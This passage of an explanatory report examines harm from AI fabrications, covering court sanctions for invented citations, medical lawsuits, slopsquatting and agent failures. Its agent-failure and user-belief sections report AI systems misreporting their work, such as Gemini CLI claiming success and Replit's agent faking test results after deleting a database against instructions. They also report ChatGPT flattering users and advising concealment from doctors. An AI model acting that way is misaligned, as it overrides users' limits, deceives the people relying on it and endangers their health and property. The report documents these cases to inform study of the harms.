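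There are some signs that reported harm to direct users is growing. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports in a category called "computer human interaction" rose. That category includes cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long use of a chatbot. These cases harm direct users but need not involve an invented fact. Reports of malicious use have grown even faster, about eightfold since 2022.

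### What the counts leave out

All these studies depend on somebody noticing a failure and making it public. Li and colleagues expect sensational events such as deepfakes to be overrepresented, and according to the slides, harm to celebrities probably is too. This can greatly distort comparisons. Suppose fabricated answers harm 1,000 users in a year and deepfakes harm 1,000 other people. If journalists cover one in 100 of the harmed users and one in ten of the deepfake victims, a database will contain 10 harmed users and 100 deepfake victims.

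Fabrication is probably easy to miss partly because the user has to discover it. A court filing is public, and an opponent has a motive to check it. But a person who plans a diet around an invented study may never learn that the study doesn't exist, and so has nothing to report.

Users who do find out may choose not to report it. Li and colleagues note that people may conceal unsanctioned use of AI at work or in universities, so it rarely appears in the databases even if it is common. Companies also have little reason to report their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) likewise finds too little reporting from developers and users. A confidential database would be a partial remedy. Aviation already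 has one, and the research organisation MITRE is developing one for AI. The slides describing MITRE's database leave open how to persuade end users to contribute.

Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they leave out slow harms almost entirely. If a student absorbed a few invented facts every week for a year, neither database would count it as an incident. Li and colleagues suggest that the slow harms of weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation may fall largely on end users, and that counting them could change the balance of harm between users and third parties.

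The counts also can't establish causes. In the preprint of May 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that failures "precipitated" harms. In the version published that October, they changed much of this to "associated with" and called the analysis "strictly correlative". The weaker wording is right because the counts show only that hallucination appears alongside harm to direct users more often than any other failure does. They don't show how many of those users would have escaped harm if the model had answered correctly. For example, some motions with invented citations would have failed even with real ones.

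Finally, a count of incidents doesn't show the rate of harm, because it doesn't account for how many people use the systems. Imagine that 10,000 lawyers use chatbots for research in one year and the press reports 10 filings with invented cases. The next year 100,000 lawyers use them and the press reports 40. The count has quadrupled, but the reported rate has fallen from one filing per 1,000 lawyers to one per 2,500. Aviation avoids this problem by adjusting deaths for passenger miles, and by that measure they have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a similar adjustment for AI, to distinguish a rise in harm from wider use or greater media interest. For fabrication, this would require knowing how many people ask generative systems for facts and act on the answers, but incident databases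 don't record the many occasions when nothing went wrong.

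## Penalties for passing on fabricated material

Users often pass a chatbot's answer on to someone else, who may penalise them for any fabrication discovered in it. Courts provide the best record of this harm, because judges usually publish their decisions. The tenant would be found out as soon as the landlord's lawyer told the judge that *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* doesn't exist.

The penalty is for passing the material on. According to *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, using generative AI does not break the court's rules, but lawyers can break them "at the point of signing and filing". The court in the tenant's case would have had no reason to impose a penalty if the tenant had only read about *Brandt* on a screen.

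### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025, after noticing how little data existed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. There are exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. Each entry records who used the AI, the tool if known, the outcome and the kind of error:

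| Charlotin's label | What went wrong | Example from the tenant's case | Fabrication as defined here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source doesn't exist | *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* | Yes |
| False quotes | The source is real but doesn't contain the words | An invented quotation from *Javins* | Yes |
| Misrepresented | The source is real but doesn't support the point | A heating case the landlord won, cited as a win for the tenant | No |
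| Outdated advice | The law has changed | The old deadline for an answer | No |

Many entries carry more than one label, but some carry only "misrepresented", so the total somewhat overstates the number of cases with fabrications.

That total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Experts, judges and others made up most of the rest.

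Not every entry records a penalty. Of the 587 US entries for lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and 158 list a sum of money above one dollar. The median sum is $3,000, and some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. Many other entries record a warning or an order to explain what happened.

The total isn't a rate either, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated text. Even the number of known cases depends on who is counting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases with AI problems in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's count for the whole United Kingdom reached 100 in October, but his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well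 as confirmed ones.

In February 2026, Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, for another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop mainly to better models, and told Robert that there aren't many cases "all things considered".

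The decline is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it lists for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were apparently older decisions. The counts for recent quarters may therefore still rise. The errors may also be getting harder to catch. Elrod observed that false quotations and misstatements attributed to real cases now often replace wholly invented cases, and a search for the case name won't reveal them.

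### Which lawyers

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the lawyers behind 114 US cases in the database, from June 2023 to early October 2025. They came from 129 firms and government offices, since some cases involved more than one. Sixty-five of these were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were small. Two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

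Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have too little time and too few staff. That seems likely, though the figures alone can't establish it. Small practices may file a large share of the documents in the kinds of cases where these errors are discovered, and Pfefferkorn doesn't compare the 129 firms with all firms that appear in court. Large firms may use AI just as much but have someone who checks citations before filing.

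It is even less certain which tools were involved, because only 34 of the 114 cases identified one. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT. Six involved tools from Westlaw, one of the two main US legal research services, and three involved tools from its rival Lexis. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it, rather than because it invents cases more often.

### Honesty, and tools sold to lawyers

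The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline in New York filed a brief with seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real appeals judge among those who had supposedly decided it. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had deliberately avoided learning the truth and made misleading statements to the court, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty.

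Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the decision as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis loaded the opinion's full text, including working citation links that led to more fake cases. They removed the text within days.

*Fletcher* was an appeal against a trial court's order that a lawyer and the lawyer's firm pay about $33,000 in opponents' fees for suing without a proper investigation. Heather Hersh, a colleague at the firm, wrote the final brief, in which the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and at first didn't mention AI. The judges checked the free databases that Hersh named and found none of the quotations. When asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI but claimed it was only to organise and structure the arguments, a claim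 the judges didn't believe.

Hersh had to pay $2,500. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if Hersh had been more forthcoming. The firm won its appeal against the $33,000 order despite the invented quotations.

In the asylum case *Lnu v. Blanche*, Mike Singh Sethi signed a brief that cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". He later told the court that they were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which are real cases but have different page references and don't support Sethi's points. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

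Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's briefs, and Sethi and Rounds admitted that they didn't normally check the citations. They eventually accepted that a writer had probably used AI against the firm's policy. The firm is therefore best understood as the direct user. Its two lawyers were punished even though, by their account, neither had knowingly seen the chatbot's answer.

The Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury in each filing whether AI helped write it. The judges said the penalties were severe because of the repeated dishonesty, and held that a lawyer who discovers such an error must tell the court at once and disclose where it came from. Much of this harm therefore came from the lawyers' conduct after the fabrication.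 As in *Fletcher*, the clients won. They were asylum seekers, and the court had already granted their petition.

Admitting to fabricated material doesn't always prevent a heavy penalty. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence. The judges became suspicious because his brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI product. The brief cited real authorities but contained three quotations that appear in none of them, and it misstated the results of two cases. Howe admitted everything when the court asked, and he had never faced discipline in a 40-year career.

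The judges thanked Howe for being candid, but they removed Howe from the case, refused any pay for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. Those penalties may well have cost Howe more than Hersh's $2,500. Both Elrod and the Ninth Circuit wrote that honesty could have brought a lighter penalty, but comparing the cases doesn't show how much lighter, since different courts decided them and the errors differed. Howe's client also had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

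Howe was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and may have trusted it because of its source. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong before using it, even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". By that standard, a well-known brand is no defence. An ordinary internet search can carry the same risk. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 report in *The Guardian* that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, which apparently came from an AI answer to a search.

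The largest US penalty against lawyers in the October count came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) gives the total as $110,204.38, made up of a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees. The briefs had cited 15 nonexistent cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers later deleted the fake citations but left in the statements of law they had been cited to support, which the judge called a cover-up. He also dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again.

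The client may have been the one who used AI. According to the ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, the defendants described Couvrette, a plaintiff, as an experienced self-represented litigant who had probably drafted the briefs with AI. The judge noted that Couvrette's lawyers offered no evidence against this, and held that Couvrette was partly responsible. If the defendants were right, Couvrette was the direct user and lost the whole lawsuit, while the lawyers who passed on the work paid most of the money.

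Most penalties are far smaller, and they vary widely between courts. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) charged one lawyer $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine imposed no fine but ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write new procedures for the firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe describes a Mississippi fee dispute in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years.

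### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves make up about 59% of the US entries, yet courts seem to fine them less often. About 30 entries worldwide dated 4 to 17 November 2025 involve such people. More than half of these record no penalty, and 10 record only a warning. In one of the other three, the court struck out a filing by a couple suing an insurer in Washington state, and the couple paid $100.

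People probably lose more than these outcomes suggest. A lawyer risks money, time and reputation in someone else's case, while the tenant risks losing their home, because the invented precedent was the main legal support for withholding the rent. Once the judge disregards *Brandt*, a lawyer might have been able to replace it with a real case, but the tenant may not know how to find one or may have too little time left to file it. The judge may also be less willing to trust the tenant's account of the broken heating after discovering that the precedent was invented.

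Asking the chatbot again can make matters worse. In an Indiana case against the lender Santander, the court let a plaintiff without a lawyer file a "Case Law Verification Index" to clear up the problem, but the index contained more hallucinations.

Some people also have to pay the other side's costs. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a man suing Amazon without a lawyer had to pay what the company spent responding to his invented citations. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could find even a modest bill very hard to pay.

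It is harder to tell how often people lose a case because of a fabrication. A Minnesota court permanently dismissed James Grimmer's complaint against Citibank after he cited several nonexistent cases. But he had apologised and the judge declined to sanction him over the citations, so the complaint may well have failed for other reasons. Courts do sometimes end a case over the citations themselves. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports one such decision from June 2026. The court's chief justice added that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases", which harms third parties.

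Pfefferkorn points out that better training for lawyers won't help this group. Its members have no professional body to warn them, and many use a free chatbot because they can't afford legal advice.

### Research, journalism and consulting

Outside court, penalties depend much more on whether anyone checks and whether the person who finds the error has power over the user. Researchers seem to face little risk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. They were especially common in papers by small teams and by early-career researchers. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

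Writers caught passing on fabricated material can have their work retracted. In 2025 the news site Retraction Watch checked 18 citations in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a Springer Nature textbook, and found that two-thirds either didn't exist or contained substantial errors. The publisher then decided to retract the book. The author didn't say whether a language model had written any of it, so the use of AI is an inference.

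Charlotin's database lists a November 2025 decision in which a court in Darmstadt, Germany, reduced an expert witness's fee to zero over a submission containing fabricated material. The database marks the use of AI as implied, so the court may have inferred it from the text.

The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia admitted using AI for a summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed in May 2025. Ten of the 15 books didn't exist, though the list attributed them to real authors. Buscaglia had not checked the entries. King Features, which had supplied the list to newspapers, ended its relationship with him. The newspaper had not used the chatbot, so the damage to its reputation was a harm to a third party.

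A publisher that doesn't care about its reputation may lose nothing by publishing fabricated material. In June 2026 Techdirt's *hallucinations* page carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about the site News-USA Today. Within two months the site had quoted five supposed experts from the group who don't exist. The complaint mentions no penalty for the site, though it had published invented opinions in the group's name.

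The best-known consulting case involved the Australian branch of Deloitte. The government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that don't exist. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and removed an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The direct user in this case was an organisation, Deloitte, which lost part of its fee and some of its reputation. The government was a third party that had paid for a report containing invented evidence.

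## Injury and loss from acting on fabricated answers

A fabricated answer can also hurt a user who never shows it to anyone but acts on it, perhaps by changing a dose or booking a journey. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that it has sent the papers to the court. The tenant therefore doesn't send them, misses the deadline, and may lose by default. The landlord's lawyer had a motive to check *Brandt*, but only the tenant sees this message, and the tenant believes it.

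The evidence here is weaker than for court filings, where judges usually establish that a cited case doesn't exist before they penalise the lawyer. Most of the incidents below come from news interviews, users' own posts and legal complaints, which give one side's account before a court has weighed it.

It is also often unclear whether the user acted on a fabrication or on other bad advice. Advice can be dangerous even if it contains no invented facts. Anyone can identify a fabrication by looking for the item and finding that it doesn't exist, but it takes someone with the right expertise to judge whether advice suited a particular person.

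### A delayed trip to hospital

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024, he started asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about his health. Its early answers told him to consult a healthcare provider, but his lawyers allege that these reminders became rarer the more he used it.

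On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. He then spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner, following a recovery plan from ChatGPT. On 13 July he called an ambulance with chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospital staff found massive blood clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism).

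The alleged advice contains several kinds of error:

| What ChatGPT allegedly told Winters | Fabrication? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| His condition would become serious only after 8–10 more episodes | Probably | Search the medical literature for such a threshold |
| He was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend | Probably, the figure | Look for any source for it |
| He had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure | No, the disorder is real | Examine the patient |
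| Tenderness in his groin, hours before the emergency, was "not something dangerous" | No, a bad judgment | Ask what a doctor would have done with the same information |

The threshold is the clearest candidate for a fabrication, because it is specific and apparently has no basis in medicine. But the number comes from the lawyers' summary. The sentence they quote directly gives no number, only the claim that Winters was "nowhere near the count or depth" that leads to being permanently bedbound. The diagnosis probably did more harm than the number, because it explained away the symptoms and a search would have confirmed that dysautonomia is a real condition. A hospital doctor later wrote that Winters did not appear to have it.

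The lawsuit's summary oversimplifies the cause of the embolism. Winters's doctors attributed it to his immobility, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner a cause of the clots. But they also thought a series of smaller clots might have produced his earlier symptoms. If those clots caused the first dizzy spell on 4 June, they formed before his weeks in the recliner, and the advice harmed him mainly by delaying treatment. Even without the advice, Winters would probably have moved less than usual, because standing up made him feel faint.

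Several people could have caught the error. His wife is a registered nurse, and members of his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital. When he mentioned the church members, ChatGPT allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave" and said most people didn't understand it. The day after the embolism, it allegedly encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended.

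OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. It added that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue, The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports. Winters wants damages and a halt to the company's dedicated health product until independent auditors find it safe. He says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he lost his job, ministry and home.

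### A plan to stop a seizure drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died in February 2026. According to the family's law firm, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Colliander (2026) reports in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* that Wan's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October.

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped Wan reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the alleged plan lasted 25 days and that GPT-4o allegedly told Wan to hide it from her doctors. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and that ChatGPT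 also reassured her about warning signs.

A tapering schedule is a plan rather than a statement of fact, so it isn't a fabrication merely because a model composed it. The numbers in this one might even be sound. The schedule lasted 25 days, and the US prescribing information for lamotrigine recommends that patients who stop the drug reduce the dose over at least two weeks. The greater danger was probably stopping without medical supervision. A clinician would see that immediately, but a program that compared each number with a reference book might miss it. Any part of the chats in which ChatGPT supported the plan with an invented study or risk figure would count as fabrication.

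The link between the plan and the death is plausible but hard to prove. Stopping the drug can bring seizures back, and frequent seizures are among the main risk factors for SUDEP. But SUDEP kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medication. The day after the filing, EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested the claim that the taper contributed to Wan's death.

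Both suits concern a model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. About a suit over the overdose of another user, Sam Nelson, the company similarly said the chats took place on a version no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Whether a version is still available matters for estimating current risk, but withdrawing it doesn't help anyone who already followed its advice.

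### A published case report

Doctors have described at least one poisoning in a medical journal. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, reports on a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online, which he ate for three months.

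A man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of about 7. He developed hallucinations, tried to leave, and was placed under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over about three weeks in hospital.

The cause of the illness is much more certain here than in either lawsuit, because a laboratory measured the poison and the symptoms faded as treatment removed it. The chatbot's part is less certain, because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

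Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar answer, he probably acted on a true statement about chemistry that was dangerous as dietary advice. So none of these three cases shows an injury clearly caused by an invented medical fact. Such injuries may well occur, but the best-documented injuries mostly involve misplaced reassurance and advice that ignored the user's situation.

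### Invented policies and places

Losses of money and time are smaller, and the fabrications behind them are easier to confirm. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a language model called "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device as a security feature, though Cursor had no such policy.

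The reply spread on Reddit, and several people said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, said customers could use several machines, and blamed a software change for the logouts. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies.

"Sam" was not labeled as AI, so customers who took it for a person were, strictly speaking, third parties. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, was a direct user because it deployed the bot, and it lost subscribers over a rule it had never made. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an earlier case discussed below, a passenger acted on a chatbot's false account of the airline's policy.

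To the victim, a scam can look much like a fabricated answer. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a property business in Las Vegas, searched Google for a cruise line's telephone number, called the one in the AI-generated answer, and gave his card details to a fraudster. Scammers plant such numbers on websites, where a search system can pick them up, so the case resembles the fake papers about bixonimania rather than an answer the AI invented.

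Travellers have gone looking for places that don't exist. Miguel Ángel Góngora Meza, a guide in Peru, told the BBC in 2025 about two tourists who planned to walk alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They had paid nearly $160 to reach a country road near Mollepata. Góngora Meza recognised the canyon's name as a blend of two unrelated places. He warned that people who follow such directions could end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a telephone signal. These two met a guide before starting the walk, so they lost only money and time.

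The same BBC report describes a couple in Japan who relied on ChatGPT for the time of the last cable car down a mountain and were stranded when they found it already closed. ChatGPT may have used an old timetable rather than invented the time.

In January 2026, visitors were arriving in Weldborough, a village in Tasmania, to look for hot springs that do not exist. A tour company had described the springs in an AI-generated article on its website, and its owner admitted that nobody had checked the article properly. The visitors were third parties, but the company, as the direct user, suffered a wave of online abuse.

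### Packages that nobody wrote

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. Coding models sometimes invent package names. If no package has the invented name, the installation normally fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name on the main registries, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can upload malicious code under one of them and wait for a developer to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

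The attack works only if different users get the same invented name. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker would want the names that always come back, and a developer can't discover that those are invented by repeating the prompt.

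In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced a non-existent package called "react-codeshift" to a batch of AI-written instructions for coding agents. The name was apparently a blend of two real ones. Developers had copied the instructions, spreading the name to 237 code repositories, and agents were still trying to download the package. Eriksen prevented any harm by registering the name before an attacker could.

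The risk is real, but most of the public evidence comes from researchers who registered a package name to see what would happen. A successful attack could be hard to recognise, because a developer who finds malicious code may not remember that a model suggested the package.

### Work that an agent did not do

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent reported success. It then moved the files one at a time to the folder that didn't exist. Windows treats such a move as a rename, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it.

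This is among the clearest cases of a fabricated action causing a loss. Each later step depended on a folder that didn't exist. A single command to list the folder's contents would have revealed the problem before the agent moved anything. Gupta was only experimenting, but someone with more valuable files and no backup would have lost them in the same way.

Fabrication played a smaller part in the better-known Replit case from the same month. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted a live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The deletion itself involved no false statement.

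Lemkin said that before the deletion, the agent had filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people and given false reports of test results, which hid faults in the program. After the deletion, it reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had relied on that answer, he might have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced safeguards, including separate test and live databases.

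### Discoveries that did not happen

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. The conversation, which *The New York Times* obtained and reported on that August, began with a question about pi. ChatGPT praised Brooks's remarks, and he and the chatbot went on to develop a supposed mathematical theory called "chronoarithmics".

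ChatGPT flattered Brooks about his theory and also fabricated results for it. It falsely told him that simulations based on the theory had broken industry-standard encryption, which protects payments and private messages around the world. Brooks lacked the training to judge the mathematics, but he understood what broken encryption would mean, and he wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and it kept reassuring him. The delusion ended after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

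When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it fabricated again, telling him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript and confirmed with the company that ChatGPT couldn't do this. Brooks's delusion was already over by then, but the false claim might have persuaded him that he didn't need to report the problem himself.

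Brooks is now suing, and his lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. Steakin (2025) reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* that a user in Wisconsin has brought a similar suit, claiming that the chatbot led to more than 60 days in hospital for manic episodes and delusions. In such cases it is hard to separate the effect of an invented result from that of constant agreement or of an illness that was already developing. The invented results probably mattered more than usual for Brooks, because ChatGPT gave them to him as evidence when he repeatedly asked for it.

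### How the cases compare

| Case | Harm | Reversible? | Time before discovery | Evidence that the output caused it | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters | Near-fatal embolism | Partly | About five weeks | Moderate: chats and hospital notes, but two possible causal paths | Probably in part |
| Wan | Death | No | Apparently after death | Plausible, untested in court | Not clearly |
| Bromide poisoning | Psychosis, three weeks in hospital | Yes | Three months | Strong for bromide, weak for the chatbot | Probably not |
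| Cursor | Cancelled subscriptions | Mostly | Probably days | Strong | Yes |
| "Sacred Canyon" | About $160 and a wasted journey | No, but small | On the way there | Fairly strong, from one witness | Yes |
| "react-codeshift" | None known | Not applicable | Unclear, possibly months | Strong for the spread of the name | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Lost files | Apparently not | Minutes | Strong, from the record of commands | Yes |
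| Replit | Deleted database, hidden faults | Yes | Hours to days | Strong for the deletion, which wasn't a fabrication | Yes, data and reports |
| Brooks | Three weeks of delusion | Largely | Three weeks | Fairly strong: full transcript | Yes |

The clearest fabrications have mostly led people to lose money, files or a day's travel, while the link to fabrication is least certain for the worst injuries. This is partly because some errors can be noticed sooner than others. A missing folder leaves a record, and a traveller can see that there is no canyon. Physical symptoms are slower to appear and more ambiguous. Winters's dizziness was compatible with ChatGPT's diagnosis for weeks, and Wan may have felt well at each lower dose.

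The table also reflects which cases become public. Lawyers take up deaths and near-deaths, and programmers publish their own logs, so nobody has assembled a representative sample of either kind of case. Injuries from invented medical facts are especially likely to be missing, because both patient and doctor may blame the disease for the patient's decline.

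## Why users believe fabricated answers

A fabricated answer harms its user only if the user relies on it, by acting on it or passing it on. Researchers call reliance on a wrong answer overreliance. The tenant relies on *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* because it looks like a real precedent and the tenant doesn't know enough case law to recognise it as false. Looking it up would take time and seems unnecessary, so the tenant files it.

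*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer. It distinguishes reliance on an answer from scepticism, which is recognising that the answer may be wrong, and verification, which is checking it against another source. A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers therefore often know that people followed a wrong answer, but not whether they doubted it first.

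In simple terms, a check is worthwhile when

$$q\,p\,L>c$$

Here $p$ is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from relying on a wrong answer, $q$ is the chance that a check would expose the error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose the tenant sees one chance in 100 that the case is false, puts the loss at $5,000, and expects a law library search to expose nine in ten false cases. The search is then worth $45, which is probably less than a day's wages. If the tenant saw one chance in five, it would be worth $900. Few people work this out in numbers, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people do check more or less depending on the value, cost and stakes.

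### Wording that gives no warning

Users might expect a model to sound unsure when it is guessing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this on five open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each model 142 factual questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". They registered their hypotheses before scoring the answers.

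The models gave no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference is too small to help users much. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a user who believed only the unhedged answers would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with a measure called AUROC. A reader given one wrong answer and one right answer at random could guess that the more hesitant one is wrong, and toss a coin if both sound equally sure. AUROC is the share of these guesses that would be correct. The models' wording gave 0.56, where coin tosses alone would give 0.5 and a perfect signal would give 1.

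Because these figures cover errors of every kind, including popular misconceptions, they don't measure fabrication alone. The coders also put plain statements in the same category as statements with words like "likely", so some "unhedged" answers contained a weak hedge.

Answers can also sound sourced without showing a source. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. The conversations, which people had shared publicly or agreed to donate, date from 2023 to 2025. Software found appeals to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the phrases the software found were false alarms. Even after correcting for that, answers with appeals to authority outnumber those with web addresses by about 16 to 1. Some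 users may have seen links on screen that the saved records don't contain.

### Users who can't tell

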